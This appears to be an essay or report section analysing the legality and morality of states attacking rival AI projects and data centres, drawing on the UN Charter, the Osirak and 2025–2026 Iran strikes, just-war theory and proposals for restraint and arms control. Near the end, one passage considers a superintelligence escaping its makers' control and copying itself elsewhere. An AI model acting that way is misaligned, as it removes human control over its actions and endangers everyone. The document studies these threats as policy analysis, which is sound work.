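Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars states from threatening or using force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of another state. The Security Council can authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. Without that authorisation, a state may use force only under Article 51, which preserves its right to defend itself or another state "if an armed attack occurs". That right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

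Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait for an attack to begin before using force. Middle East Eye reports that the legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions: a state may act against a distant threat, only against an imminent attack, or only once an attack has started. Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame says in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that pre-emptive strikes are always illegal unless the Security Council authorises them.

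The middle position goes back to 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Taken literally, this test would rule out almost any attack on an AI programme, because a government that spends weeks selecting targets has time to deliberate.

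Many lawyers now apply the formula more loosely. D'Alessandra explains in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026) that a threat can be imminent either because the attack is about to happen or because the defender has reached its last chance to prevent it. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt defends the second reading in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). He requires that the adversary has committed itself to attacking, that it is able to attack, and that the defender is about to lose its last chance of an effective defence. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and needs the Council's permission.

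The condition that the adversary be able to attack is a serious obstacle to justifying a strike on an AI project. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence would not give a rival a decisive advantage if other states could still deter it after it was built. So a government that expects such an advantage has to attack before the system exists, when the rival does not yet have the capability that would make its own attack imminent. Schmitt is willing to treat the condition as met when an adversary will probably have a nuclear capability soon and could then hide it underground. A lawyer might extend this reasoning to superintelligence, but its military effects are unknown, unlike those of a nuclear weapon.

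The word "imminent" also causes confusion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect states to threaten sabotage against AI projects they see as "imminent threats to their survival". The legal test is whether an armed attack is imminent, and finishing a model is not an attack, even if the project is weeks from completion and alarms every neighbouring government.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours and armed the contra rebels, and said it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels Nicaragua had supplied. The Court ruled against the United States, holding that giving weapons to rebels is not an armed attack. A state can therefore suffer an illegal use of force without gaining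 the right to use force in return.

The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* cites this judgment to support the view that an armed attack must already have happened before a state may use force in self-defence. But the Court expressly did not decide what a state may do about an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the question. It also found that the only limits on a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. By the same reasoning, a state breaks no law by building the world's most capable AI unless it has agreed not to.

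### Resolution 487 and the High-level Panel

Israel called its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor anticipatory self-defence. Twelve days later the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which "strongly condemns" the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and recognises Iraq's right to redress. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for it, according to the Council's voting record. Washington said at the time that the "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough to justify force, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*.

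Resolution 487 is the nearest thing to a ruling on an attack like the ones Stokes discussed, but an attack over AI would differ in two ways. First, the Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that international inspectors were satisfied with its conduct. AI has no such treaty or inspectors, so neither a state accused of building a dangerous system nor its accuser could cite a record of compliance or breach. Second, the Council could condemn Israel because no permanent member vetoed the resolution. If the United States or China bombed the other's data centres, the attacker could veto any resolution against it.

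The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 reopened the debate over preventive force. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, appointed a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which reported in 2004. It accepted that a state may strike first against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. It said a state that feared a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused, there would be "by definition, time to pursue other strategies", such as negotiation, deterrence and containment. Iranians Global quotes this passage and credits it to Annan.

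That last step is doubtful for AI. The Council may refuse because of one member's veto, which is no evidence of how much time is left. A rival three weeks from a decisive advantage might have no plan to attack anyone that month, yet three weeks would be too short for containment. The panel's better argument was that allowing one state to act on its own judgement means allowing all of them to. American and Chinese leaders could each sincerely believe that the other country was close to dominance, and a right of prevention would then entitle both to attack.

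### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, called Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran a "preventative strike", according to *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?*. This was a major concession, because most lawyers reject preventive self-defence. Israel's letter to the Security Council instead described an imminent threat and ongoing Iranian aggression, though it did not mention Article 51 (Just Security). The United States cited Article 51 when it reported its strikes on three nuclear sites, which it said it had carried out to defend Israel (US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025)).

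Schmitt thought reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether Israel's attack on Iran was legal, while Milanovic concluded that it was illegal. Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and Schmitt argued that people who make such threats should bear the risk of others taking them seriously. American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a nuclear bomb, but Iran could perhaps have built one quickly and in secret. The weakest part of Israel's case was its claim to have run out of time, because American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack.

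The American and Israeli attack of February 2026 was harder to defend. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) listed Iranian hostility since 1979 and said Washington had exhausted peaceful means. Six weeks later, the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) stated that the government was not relying on imminence. It argued that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025, and that a state need not justify each new attack in an ongoing conflict. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law had made a similar argument for Israel's 2025 attack, dating the conflict to Iran's missile and drone attack of April 2024.

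*On the State Department Memorandum* points out that this argument mixes up two sets of rules. Lawyers ask whether an armed conflict exists to decide whether the Geneva Conventions protect soldiers and civilians, so they set the threshold very low, and capturing a single soldier can be enough. If an existing conflict also excused a state from justifying new attacks, one border incident could permit an invasion years later. Nobody accepts that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was legal because the two countries had been fighting since 2014. President Trump had also declared the 2025 war over.

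In 2025, the Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen accepted a version of the ongoing-conflict argument, but they wrote in Just Security that Israel still had to show its attack was necessary and proportionate. In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, also in Just Security, they find the argument much weaker in 2026, after several ceasefires and the damage to Iran's nuclear programme.

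The ongoing-conflict argument would be dangerous if applied to AI. American and Chinese hackers have been breaking into each other's networks for years. If a government called these intrusions a continuing armed conflict, it could bomb the other side's data centres at any time without pointing to a new attack. The State Department goes further in a footnote to its memorandum, saying that the last effective chance to defend against a hostile state's nuclear attack may come before that state has the weapon. Replacing "nuclear weapon" with "superintelligence" would make this a legal case for a preventive strike on an AI project, close to the case that Washington voted to condemn in 1981.

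Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, briefly offered another defence. He said Israel was going to attack Iran anyway and Iran would then hit American forces, so the United States struck first. Eliav Lieblich rejects this argument with a hypothetical in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*. Ira warns that if Isabella attacks him, he will shoot Usa. If Usa has nothing to do with Isabella, she might be entitled to stop Ira first. If she is helping Isabella plan the attack, she has to stop helping. The United States had planned the war with Israel for months, so it had to stop helping Israel. The same would apply to members of an AI coalition if they planned to sabotage Chinese data centres and then cited China's expected retaliation as a reason to strike first.

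Shany and Cohen describe a broad consensus among international lawyers that the 2026 attack was illegal, though *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends it. Many governments were much more forgiving. Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying it under international law would have "relatively little effect". Spain objected. Shany and Cohen see a return of the idea, from NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo, that an intervention can be "illegal but legitimate". Sharon, in *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar*, reports similar views from experts who put morality ahead of a strict reading of the Charter.

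On 11 March 2026 the Security Council demanded that Iran stop attacking the Gulf states and Jordan, but it did not mention the attack on Iran itself, which Iran's Mission to the United Nations calls an act of aggression. Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, argues that this undermines the whole design of Article 51, under which a state is supposed to defend itself only until the Council takes over. The Council can't do so when a permanent member is one of the combatants. He concludes that both sides fell back on self-help, which he considers understandable but illegal. The Council would be equally unable to take over in a war between the United States and China over AI, because both countries have a veto.

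### When a cyber operation counts as force

Most governments and lawyers compare a cyber operation with a conventional attack that would have similar effects. If hackers open a dam and flood a town, they have used force just as if they had bombed the dam. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013, revised in 2017), written by experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, takes this approach. The experts agreed that the Stuxnet worm was a use of force because it wrecked centrifuges, but they disagreed about whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack.

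Stealing a rival's model is not force, however valuable the model, because the owner still has it. Corrupting a training run is harder to classify, because it could waste a billion dollars' worth of computing without damaging any machines. If force requires physical damage, this would not count, though it could still be an illegal intervention in the victim's affairs. But the French defence ministry said in 2019 that an operation with no physical effects might count as force, and that a cyber attack causing considerable economic damage could be an armed attack. Nearly everyone would call it force if hackers made the chips overheat and burn.

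The legal consequences would depend on who the victim was. The United States does not accept the Court's distinction between force and armed attack, and holds that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. In its view, burning out a few racks of chips might justify an armed response. Governments that follow the Court would allow the victim only measures short of force, such as sanctions or hacking back without causing damage. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction hope covert sabotage will stay below the level of war, but Chinese and American officials could draw that line in different places.

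### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. A state can break Article 2(4) by going to war and then choose only lawful targets, or defend itself legally and then commit war crimes.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains the rules on targets. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. Everything else is civilian, and an attacker must not aim at it. For data centres, the important criteria are use, meaning what the armed forces do with the building now, and purpose, meaning what they will do with it later.

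A contract with an army therefore does not by itself make a company's buildings lawful targets. Iran named 18 technology companies as targets in 2026, but it would have had to show that a particular building was serving an enemy's military. Some commercial data centres clearly do. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on a public cloud and that Amazon hosts the American Maven system. The Intercept (2026) suggests that server farms may now have the same legal status as bomb factories. That is true of those that store intelligence or run targeting software, but not of a centre that only handles food deliveries.

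A data centre's past work does not make it a lawful target. If it trained a model that an army now uses elsewhere, but has since returned to civilian work, destroying it would bring no definite military advantage. If it is still updating that model, it is a lawful target. So even in wartime, producing the world's most capable AI does not by itself make a data centre a target, though it could become one as soon as an army starts using it.

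An attacker who is unsure has to treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said that Iran had struck Amazon's data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting its enemies, but an attacker has to establish that role before striking. Vincent Boulanin, an arms researcher based in Sweden, told Euronews that the targets were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore illegal. The Just Security article is more cautious, because nobody outside the armed forces and Amazon knows what the centres were doing. It notes, though, that American rules generally keep military data in the United States or on American bases.

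*Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls these the first documented deliberate military attacks on commercial data centres. According to SMEX, American and Israeli forces also reportedly struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one with reported links to the Revolutionary Guards. The same rules apply to those strikes.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. If a tenth of the servers in a building run military AI and the rest belong to banks and hospitals, the whole building is a lawful target, but attacking it is still illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel would not count damage to the civilian servers as part of this harm, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would. On both views, the attacker must count patients who will foreseeably die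 when a hospital's systems fail, but not people who can't open a banking app for a day.

If an army has copies of its data in five other places, destroying one data centre gains an attacker little, so the same civilian harm is harder to justify. Dispersing data centres, as Burdette and Demelash advise, could therefore give them some legal as well as physical protection. Governments also have a duty to keep military computing away from civilians where they can. South Korea built a separate military data centre, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services.

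### The moral argument for preventive force

An act can be illegal and still be right, so people who want to stop a rival's superintelligence may appeal to morality instead. Their argument has four premises:

1. The rival will gain a decisive advantage from its AI.
2. It will use that advantage to dominate others.
3. Nobody will have a later chance to resist.
4. Force would prevent this now, at a cost proportionate to the harm.

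If all four are true, it is hard to explain why a state should wait. But they all have to be true together. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24,

so about three times in four the attack would be unnecessary, useless or too harmful.

Fearon's arguments make it doubtful that AI could give a state a decisive advantage over a large nuclear power or leave that power unable to resist later. Both outcomes are more plausible when the weaker state is a neighbour without nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would have to come suddenly, because other states could keep up with a gradual improvement.

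In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that a state may attack a neighbour whose power is growing only if that neighbour also has the will to do harm. But he thought that rulers who could oppress others with impunity usually wanted to. If a growing state had already shown itself unjust or ambitious, its neighbours could demand guarantees, and go to war if it refused. In an AI race, this would mean asking for something like access to a rival's data centres before attacking them. Shany and Cohen trace the old "right of self-preservation" to the tradition of Vattel, and warn that any state could abuse it.

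In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer rejected both wars to preserve the balance of power and the strict *Caroline* formula. He allowed a state to strike first against a "sufficient threat", meaning that the enemy has shown a clear intention to do harm and is actively preparing to do so, and that waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel met this standard in June 1967, when Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran. Walzer's test depends more on how serious the danger is than on how soon an attack would come, so it suits a threat that might become irresistible before anyone fires a shot. But it still requires evidence of hostile intent, which a fast training run does not provide.

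David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), worried about what would happen if every state had a right to wage preventive war. Suppose that over a century governments see a mortal threat in 20 rival programmes and are right about one of them. They would then fight 20 wars to avert one conquest, so the right would do more good than harm only if the conquest were over 20 times as bad as an average war. Rivals in an arms race would also have a right to attack each other, which would give each a further reason to strike first. Luban therefore limited preventive war to a threatened state facing a "rogue state", one with a militaristic ideology, a record of violence and a growing ability to carry out its threats. The limit is sensible, but governments readily describe their enemies this way, and Beijing and Washington might each apply the label to the other.

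Jeff McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) starts from the view that people lose their protection against attack only if they are responsible for a wrongful threat. Most of the soldiers attacked in a preventive war have not yet done anything wrong and may know nothing of their leaders' plans. This makes preventive war much harder to justify, though McMahan does not rule it out, since leaders who are planning aggression may already be liable to attack. His objection is even stronger against an attack that would kill technicians who run the cooling in a data centre that also serves hospitals. It hardly applies to corrupting a training run, which need not hurt anyone unless the victim retaliates.

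### Four cases

The table gives the verdicts that these rules and arguments support for an armed attack on a rival's AI.

| What the rival has done | Law | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a very capable model | Illegal | Unjust |
| Also declared that it will use the model to subdue others | Illegal unless an armed attack is imminent | Possibly just |
| Begun attacking with its AI | Legal if the attack is grave and force is needed to stop it | Just within similar limits |
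| Lost control of an AI that endangers everyone | No clear right without consent or the Council's authority | Possibly just as a lesser evil |

An attack on a rival only because it has a capable model would fail almost every test. The rival has broken no rule. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to find that possessing even those was in itself an illegal threat, and a powerful model is less clearly a weapon than a warhead is, since most of its users may be companies. Walzer and Vattel would both ask for some evidence of hostile intent, and McMahan would add that the engineers have threatened nobody. The attacker could not know at the time whether it was right about the danger.

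**A declared aim of conquest.** If the rival's government announced that it would force its neighbours to submit once its system was finished, the announcement itself might be an illegal threat under Article 2(4). The neighbours could go to the Security Council, impose sanctions and arm themselves. Under Schmitt's test, the announcement would help show intent, but the neighbours would also have to show that the capability was very close and that talks had failed. Decades of threats from Iran did not persuade most lawyers that an attack was imminent.

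Here morality is more permissive than the law. If the threat is sincere, the system is nearly ready and the rival has refused guarantees, Walzer's three conditions are met, and Luban's may be too if the rival has a record of aggression. It also matters who made the declaration. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. But an essay by the head of a company falls far short of a government's threat of conquest. If the American government adopted the same words as policy, a Chinese official would have more reason for alarm, but still no right to attack.

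It seems better to keep the law strict than to relax it in response to this gap, because every government with a frightening rival would claim the exception. A state that breaks the law in a real emergency could defend itself afterwards, much as a driver might explain speeding to a hospital. This works only if other governments examine the excuse carefully, and many barely tried to in March 2026.

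**An attack in progress.** If a state's army uses AI to shut down a neighbour's power grid and hundreds of people die, the neighbour has suffered an armed attack. It may bomb the data centre that runs the AI if nothing milder would stop the attack in time. A smaller intrusion that steals files or disrupts a few offices would not justify bombing. If the attack has ended and no more are coming, bombing the data centre is a reprisal, which is illegal. Khachatryan makes this objection to the American bombing of July 2026, which followed Iranian attacks on three tankers during a ceasefire.

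The attacking AI may also be running on rented servers in a third country whose government doesn't know about it. Khachatryan stresses that self-defence allows force only against whoever is responsible for the attack, which is why he condemns Iran's strikes on gas plants and a hotel in the Gulf. Some governments, including that of the United States, claim a right to act in a third country that is unwilling or unable to stop an attack from its territory, but others reject this. Asking the host country to cut off the servers would usually be quicker and safer than an air strike. If a private company's AI did the damage without orders from its government, the attack might not legally count as the state's, although the state would have to help stop it once it knew.

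Suppose a superintelligence escapes its makers' control and endangers everyone, including the country that built it. No state has attacked another, so Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defence against an armed attack, fits badly. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice gave weight to whether Iran had specifically meant to harm American ships, which suggests that an accident is not an armed attack. *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action to stop such a system from being built. States that signed the treaty could consent to this among themselves, but they could not change the Charter for everyone else.

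States can sometimes excuse an illegal act as the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker aground off Cornwall, to burn its oil before more reached the coast, and nobody protested. But the ship was an abandoned wreck outside any state's territory. The same excuse can't justify aggression, so it would be a very uncertain defence for bombing a data centre in China or Texas. The Security Council could authorise force before any armed attack if it found a threat to peace, but the country that had lost control of its AI might veto the resolution out of fear or embarrassment.

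Morality again allows more than the law. The technicians in the building would be innocent, so the attacker could defend killing them only as a lesser evil. It would need good evidence that the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere, and it would have to weigh how much the strike would reduce the danger against the risk of starting a nuclear war. If a strike would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8, but add a 3 per cent chance of an equally bad nuclear war, it would make things worse. The country that built the AI would be in just as much danger and could cut the power itself, so other states should first share their evidence and offer to help. They would have a case for bombing only if its government refused to cut the power or no longer could.

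## Agreements and promises that could limit force

International law offers little to a state that fears a rival's future lead in AI. The UN Charter's right of self-defence does not cover a government that only expects to be helpless in three years. The rival may intend no harm, but outsiders cannot see its intentions, and its next leader may have different ones. Reassurance would have to come from promises that the leading state has reason to keep, or from limits that rivals negotiate.

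### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to. They call this policy "restraint" and what rivals fear "trampling". They think it far from clear that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, but they worry that a rival might believe it could and attack to prevent it.

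They argue that restraint would serve the United States' own interests. A preventive war would hurt the country even if it won, so avoiding one may be well worth giving up the option of overpowering a rival. Although companies build the AI, the government would have to make the promise, because it could buy or take over what they build. Rivals may also think that companies and the government are more closely tied than they are. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Google subsidiary's program that beat the best human Go players, as a sign of American state power.

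Such a promise faces the commitment problem, because it has to hold after the United States has become far stronger. The people in charge may also be replaced, or may change their minds once dominance is achievable.

A sacrifice meant to prove good intentions does not solve this, because an aggressive government would make it too. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 50 from dominating China, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 10 in a preventive war. A restrained government would give up 5, perhaps by scrapping some bombers, to avoid losing 10 in a war. An aggressive government would also give up 5, since it could then avoid the war, dominate China later and still come out 45 ahead. A bigger sacrifice would make things worse, since the aggressive government would give up as much as 60 and the restrained one no more than 10.

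A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive government does best by keeping its word. But it is unclear who would impose so large a penalty. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to China and won, and foreign governments could do little to punish a state that dominated them.

Patell and Guest suggest several steps that the United States could take soon. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and companies could write the same principle into their model specifications, which set out how a model should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before any attack, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, so similar wording might not cover an AI-enabled first strike,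 which might involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon. The Pentagon could also tell Congress more about its most secret weapons programmes, but this could backfire, because a special rule for AI-designed weapons might suggest that the United States expected to have some soon.

Any such measures would have to overcome what American officials are already saying. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) points out that the White House's March 2026 proposals for AI legislation refer to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". He doubts that President Trump's May summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing did much to reassure Xi.

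The strongest assurance would be AI that could not help anyone dominate others. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and a rival would have to confirm that the known models were harmless and that there were no secret ones. A model that refused to help dominate others might still help invent a weapon or train a successor without the same limits. Making a model's behaviour permanent across all later generations would also be dangerous, because its makers might need to correct its aims.

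Patell and Guest also explore more speculative arrangements. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States trampled a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. In another, American weapons would contain locks that stopped them from firing first. A third would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if sensors detected a first strike by the United States. A false alarm or an enemy's trick could leave the United States defenceless. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like this today.

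They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. So even an automatic penalty may need willing governments to carry it out, and with AI, those governments would be acting against the strongest state in the world.

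None of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. Few governments are likely to be that certain. A rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will be the one to gain it, or that Americans would want to trample anyone. Suppose China puts the chances of these at 50, 70 and 80 per cent. Suppose also that it considers being trampled five times as bad as a preventive war, which would remove the danger for good. It will then attack if it puts its chance of being trampled above 20 per cent, and at present that chance is

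0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28.

If American restraint lowered the last figure from 80 to 50 per cent, the total would fall to about 18 per cent and China would wait. If China were certain of the first two points, the United States would have to bring the last figure below 20 per cent, which is much harder. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

Only the United States would have to keep this promise. Outsiders might notice a small breach, such as a company deleting the passage on sovereignty from its model specification. But the most serious breach would be an attack, and by then the victim might be unable to respond.

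### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Restraint is one way to make a rival less interested in attacking. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller groups this kind of reassurance with two older methods, denial (making an attack likely to fail) and punishment (threatening to make the attacker suffer for it).

A government can practise denial by intercepting missiles, disguising or hardening its sites, or spreading the work so widely that losing one site matters little. It pays for these defences in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever they leave unprotected. Denial also works poorly when an attacker can easily try many times. A hacking team with only a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

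Threatening punishment requires less upfront investment from a state that already has powerful armed forces. But a threat to retaliate in kind may not be enough, because a state that was losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's better ones. A threat to do something worse is harder to believe, and no threat will deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. Mueller thinks nobody could bomb American AI sites without being identified, but a saboteur might stay anonymous, although sabotage usually does less damage.

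Mueller illustrates the need for reassurance with Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. His remedy is to improve their prospects if they do not attack, for instance by sharing technology or being more open about American projects. He advises making such benefits continuous and conditional on good behaviour, so that the rival always has something to lose. He also warns that reputations change slowly and that foreigners believe a government's actions over its words.

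These methods can work against each other. Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but also makes it better armed. A country that hardens its data centres cannot also leave them exposed to reassure rivals. Leaving them exposed would be difficult for the United States anyway, because its AI industry is large, has a lot of spare capacity and is mostly privately owned. Mueller recommends starting with measures that have few such side effects. For example, being able to identify who carried out a cyber attack strengthens deterrence and threatens only those who plan one.

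Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy relies mainly on denial. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave leaders as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States could follow it alone, so it requires no agreement that anyone could break. Its success would depend heavily on American companies, which would have to pay for backup sites and tighter security. Mueller expects them to resist if they are not convinced of the need.

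Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would each formally commit not to attack the other's AI progress. Washington could make this commitment official doctrine. The two countries would also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. On its own, each country would need good intelligence on the other's AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind and, above all, a society that could keep working through attacks and accidents.

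Both governments, including their intelligence services, would have to keep this pledge. A missile strike would be an obvious breach, but a corrupted training run could pass for a programming error. Mazarr relies on each side's ability to retaliate, and he accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to suffice. Other parts of his strategy could also weaken the pledge, because spies who map a rival's data centres to follow its progress also produce a list of targets.

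### Why military AI is hard to inspect

Rivals could go further and limit AI itself. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the Perry World House volume, think the prospects for this are poor for two reasons. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would have to look closely to detect cheating. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so close inspection would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

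Nuclear work needs special facilities, and an inspector in a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector checking a large AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how an army uses it. Few governments would show these to a rival, so Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

AI may also move other weapons into the dead zone. An uncrewed warship needs no cabins or life support, so it can look like a merchant ship. A software change could turn a company's crop-monitoring drones into a reconnaissance force.

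But governments can make technologies easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets still took off from above-ground pads. Military planners chose silos to protect the missiles from attack, but the silos also let each side count the other's missiles by satellite, which made limits on their number much easier to check.

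### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to deliberately draw the same kind of line for AI. Members of their "AI cartel" would agree that military systems must carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or be built so that people can check the reasons for their decisions. Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules.

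Companies might join out of self-interest. Governments are big customers and can set conditions for doing business with them. Firms also fear exclusion. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost the industry $600 million a year.

A watermark shows that a system is military, but a missing one proves nothing, since a government that wanted to cheat would leave it off. To find unmarked systems, inspectors would again have to look where governments do not want them. Armies also increasingly use civilian models, as American forces did with Claude in Iran. A rule that military AI must be distinct would make them pay for special versions or give up some of the best products available.

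Member governments and companies would have to comply, and so would their customers. An audit, a leak or a captured weapon might reveal a breach, and the violator could then lose access to the other members' technology and markets. That threat is serious for a company or a small state, but it matters much less between the United States and China because neither gets its military AI from the other.

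Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would work only if cheating brings no large or lasting advantage, reaching AGI first does not let a state eliminate its adversaries, and the rules do not expose companies' secrets. They expect the first two conditions to hold because they think the United States and China will stay roughly level. The cartel would be least reliable in the case governments fear most, in which AI offers a decisive advantage and the temptation to cheat could be overwhelming.

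Ferguson suggests that the United States and China use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system that many firewalls run on. Soviet leaders refused to discuss limits on nuclear forces until they had caught up, but Ferguson argues that China needs talks now because it is behind and vulnerable to an American attack. His argument explains Beijing's interest in limits better than Washington's, although he adds that the United States can't afford an endless arms race.

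Ferguson's plan would require both governments to restrain their own companies, and China would have to stop its companies from releasing their best open-weight models. A public release would be the easiest breach to notice, but nobody could undo it once others had downloaded the model.

### A ban on attacking AI sites

A narrower agreement would forbid attacks on AI without limiting AI itself. India and Pakistan signed an agreement of this kind for nuclear installations on 31 December 1988. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistanis feared that India would do the same to their enrichment plant at Kahuta. The agreement bars each country from damaging the other's reactors, enrichment plants and similar sites, or encouraging anyone else to. Every January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of the sites and their coordinates.

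The agreement is very short and provides for no inspectors or penalties. Each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Yet neither is known to have attacked a listed site, even when they fought at Kargil in 1999 and again in May 2025. Both probably hold back partly because a bombed reactor could spread radiation across the border, and because the other side could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

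An agreement between the United States and China could list the main data centres and chip factories and forbid both countries to bomb, sabotage or hack them. Armies, intelligence agencies and the hackers who work for them would have to comply. Allies would too, because otherwise either government could ask one to attack on its behalf. A bombing would be obvious, but the two sides might argue for months about whether sabotage had ruined a training run. A country that was sure it had been attacked could suspend the agreement or attack a similar site in return.

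Data centres would be harder to protect in this way than reactors, because bombing one releases no radiation and an attacker therefore has less to fear. Many also serve armed forces, and in a war over Taiwan a commander would want to destroy the ones that ran the enemy's targeting software. The ban would probably have to apply only in peacetime, or only to sites that did no military work. Chip factories would be difficult to include because the most important ones are in Taiwan, and Beijing would hardly sign a text that treated them as belonging to another country.

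Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would object that the threat of sabotage stops a state from trying to dominate the world through superintelligence. If a treaty protected its data centres, such a state could complete that attempt without being sabotaged.

How much a ban would lose depends on how well the threat of attack worked. In the July 2026 model of attacks on compute, a late attack gained three years at most. A ban also removes less of the threat than concrete and air defences do, because data centres remain as fragile as before. A government that was sure it faced conquest could still break the ban and attack. The ban would mainly discourage attacks made on weaker grounds, such as a false intelligence report or a quarrel about something else.

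Suppose the threat of attack reduces the yearly chance of a bid for dominance from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, but adds a 2 per cent chance of accidental war. A ban on attacks that removed both effects would do more good than harm unless a bid for dominance was more than twice as bad as such a war. These figures are invented, and people who expect superintelligence to bring permanent tyranny or extinction would consider a bid for dominance far more than twice as bad. Some of them might accept a ban that protected only sites the other side was allowed to monitor, leaving secret projects unprotected. Governments would then have a reason to declare their sites, but they would also have to solve the inspection problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

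### Where the talks stand

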